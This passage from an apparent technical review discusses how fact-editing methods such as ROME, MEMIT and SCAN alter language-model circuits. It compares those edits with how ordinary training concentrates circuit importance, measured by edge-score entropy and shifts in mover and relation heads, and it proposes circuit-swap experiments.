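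SCAN therefore edits the part of the circuit that processes the subject, as ROME and MEMIT do, and leaves the later features unchanged. Its results suggest that such an edit can be precise, but they do not show that changing the rest of the circuit improves recall. The main tests do not include multi-hop questions or questions about other relations of the edited subject. A question that never names the subject would probably not activate the stored features.

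### How ordinary training changes a circuit

Ordinary training can change every part of a circuit, so it offers a useful comparison. Ou and colleagues measured how concentrated a circuit's importance became as models learned facts about invented people. They scaled the edge scores to sum to 1 and calculated the entropy:

H = −Σ P(e) log P(e)

Four equally important edges give an entropy of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If one edge has 70% of the importance and the other three have 10% each, the entropy is about 0.94.

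Entropy fell quickly at first and then more slowly, as a smaller set of edges came to dominate. The decline slowed after seven passes through the data in GPT-2 Small, four in GPT-2 Medium and one in TinyLlama and Phi-1.5. Until then, the share of mover heads in the circuits rose from almost zero, while the share of relation heads fell. Afterwards, the connections became more stable, but recall continued to improve.

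To test whether the new connections mattered, Ou and colleagues ran the sets of edges found at different stages in GPT-2 Small throughout its training. Late in training, circuits with edges from after the change of pace performed 54% better on average than those with edges from before it. So improving the information in the old circuit was not enough to match the new one. This supports the idea that learning a fact well can involve changes beyond the subject's vector.

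The rise in mover heads may not come from changes to the heads' own weights. A head that reads from the subject may begin to output an answer only because the subject's vector now contains one, as L15H3 did after the ROME edit. Putting the trained heads into the original model, and the original heads into the trained model, would separate the effect of changed head weights from that of a changed subject vector.

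The learning task also differed from editing because Ou and colleagues taught many new facts together and did not replace old answers. Models learned new facts more easily about subjects they already had some knowledge of. Edits to existing facts share that advantage, but the new answer has to compete with an old one.

The same exchange of circuits would directly test CaKE and MCircKE. MCircKE extracts its circuit before the edit, and CaKE extracts none for the edited fact. Running the original circuit in the edited model would show whether the old connections are enough to use the new answer in a two-step question. If only a circuit extracted after training can do so, the gain depends on new connections as well as new information in the old ones.
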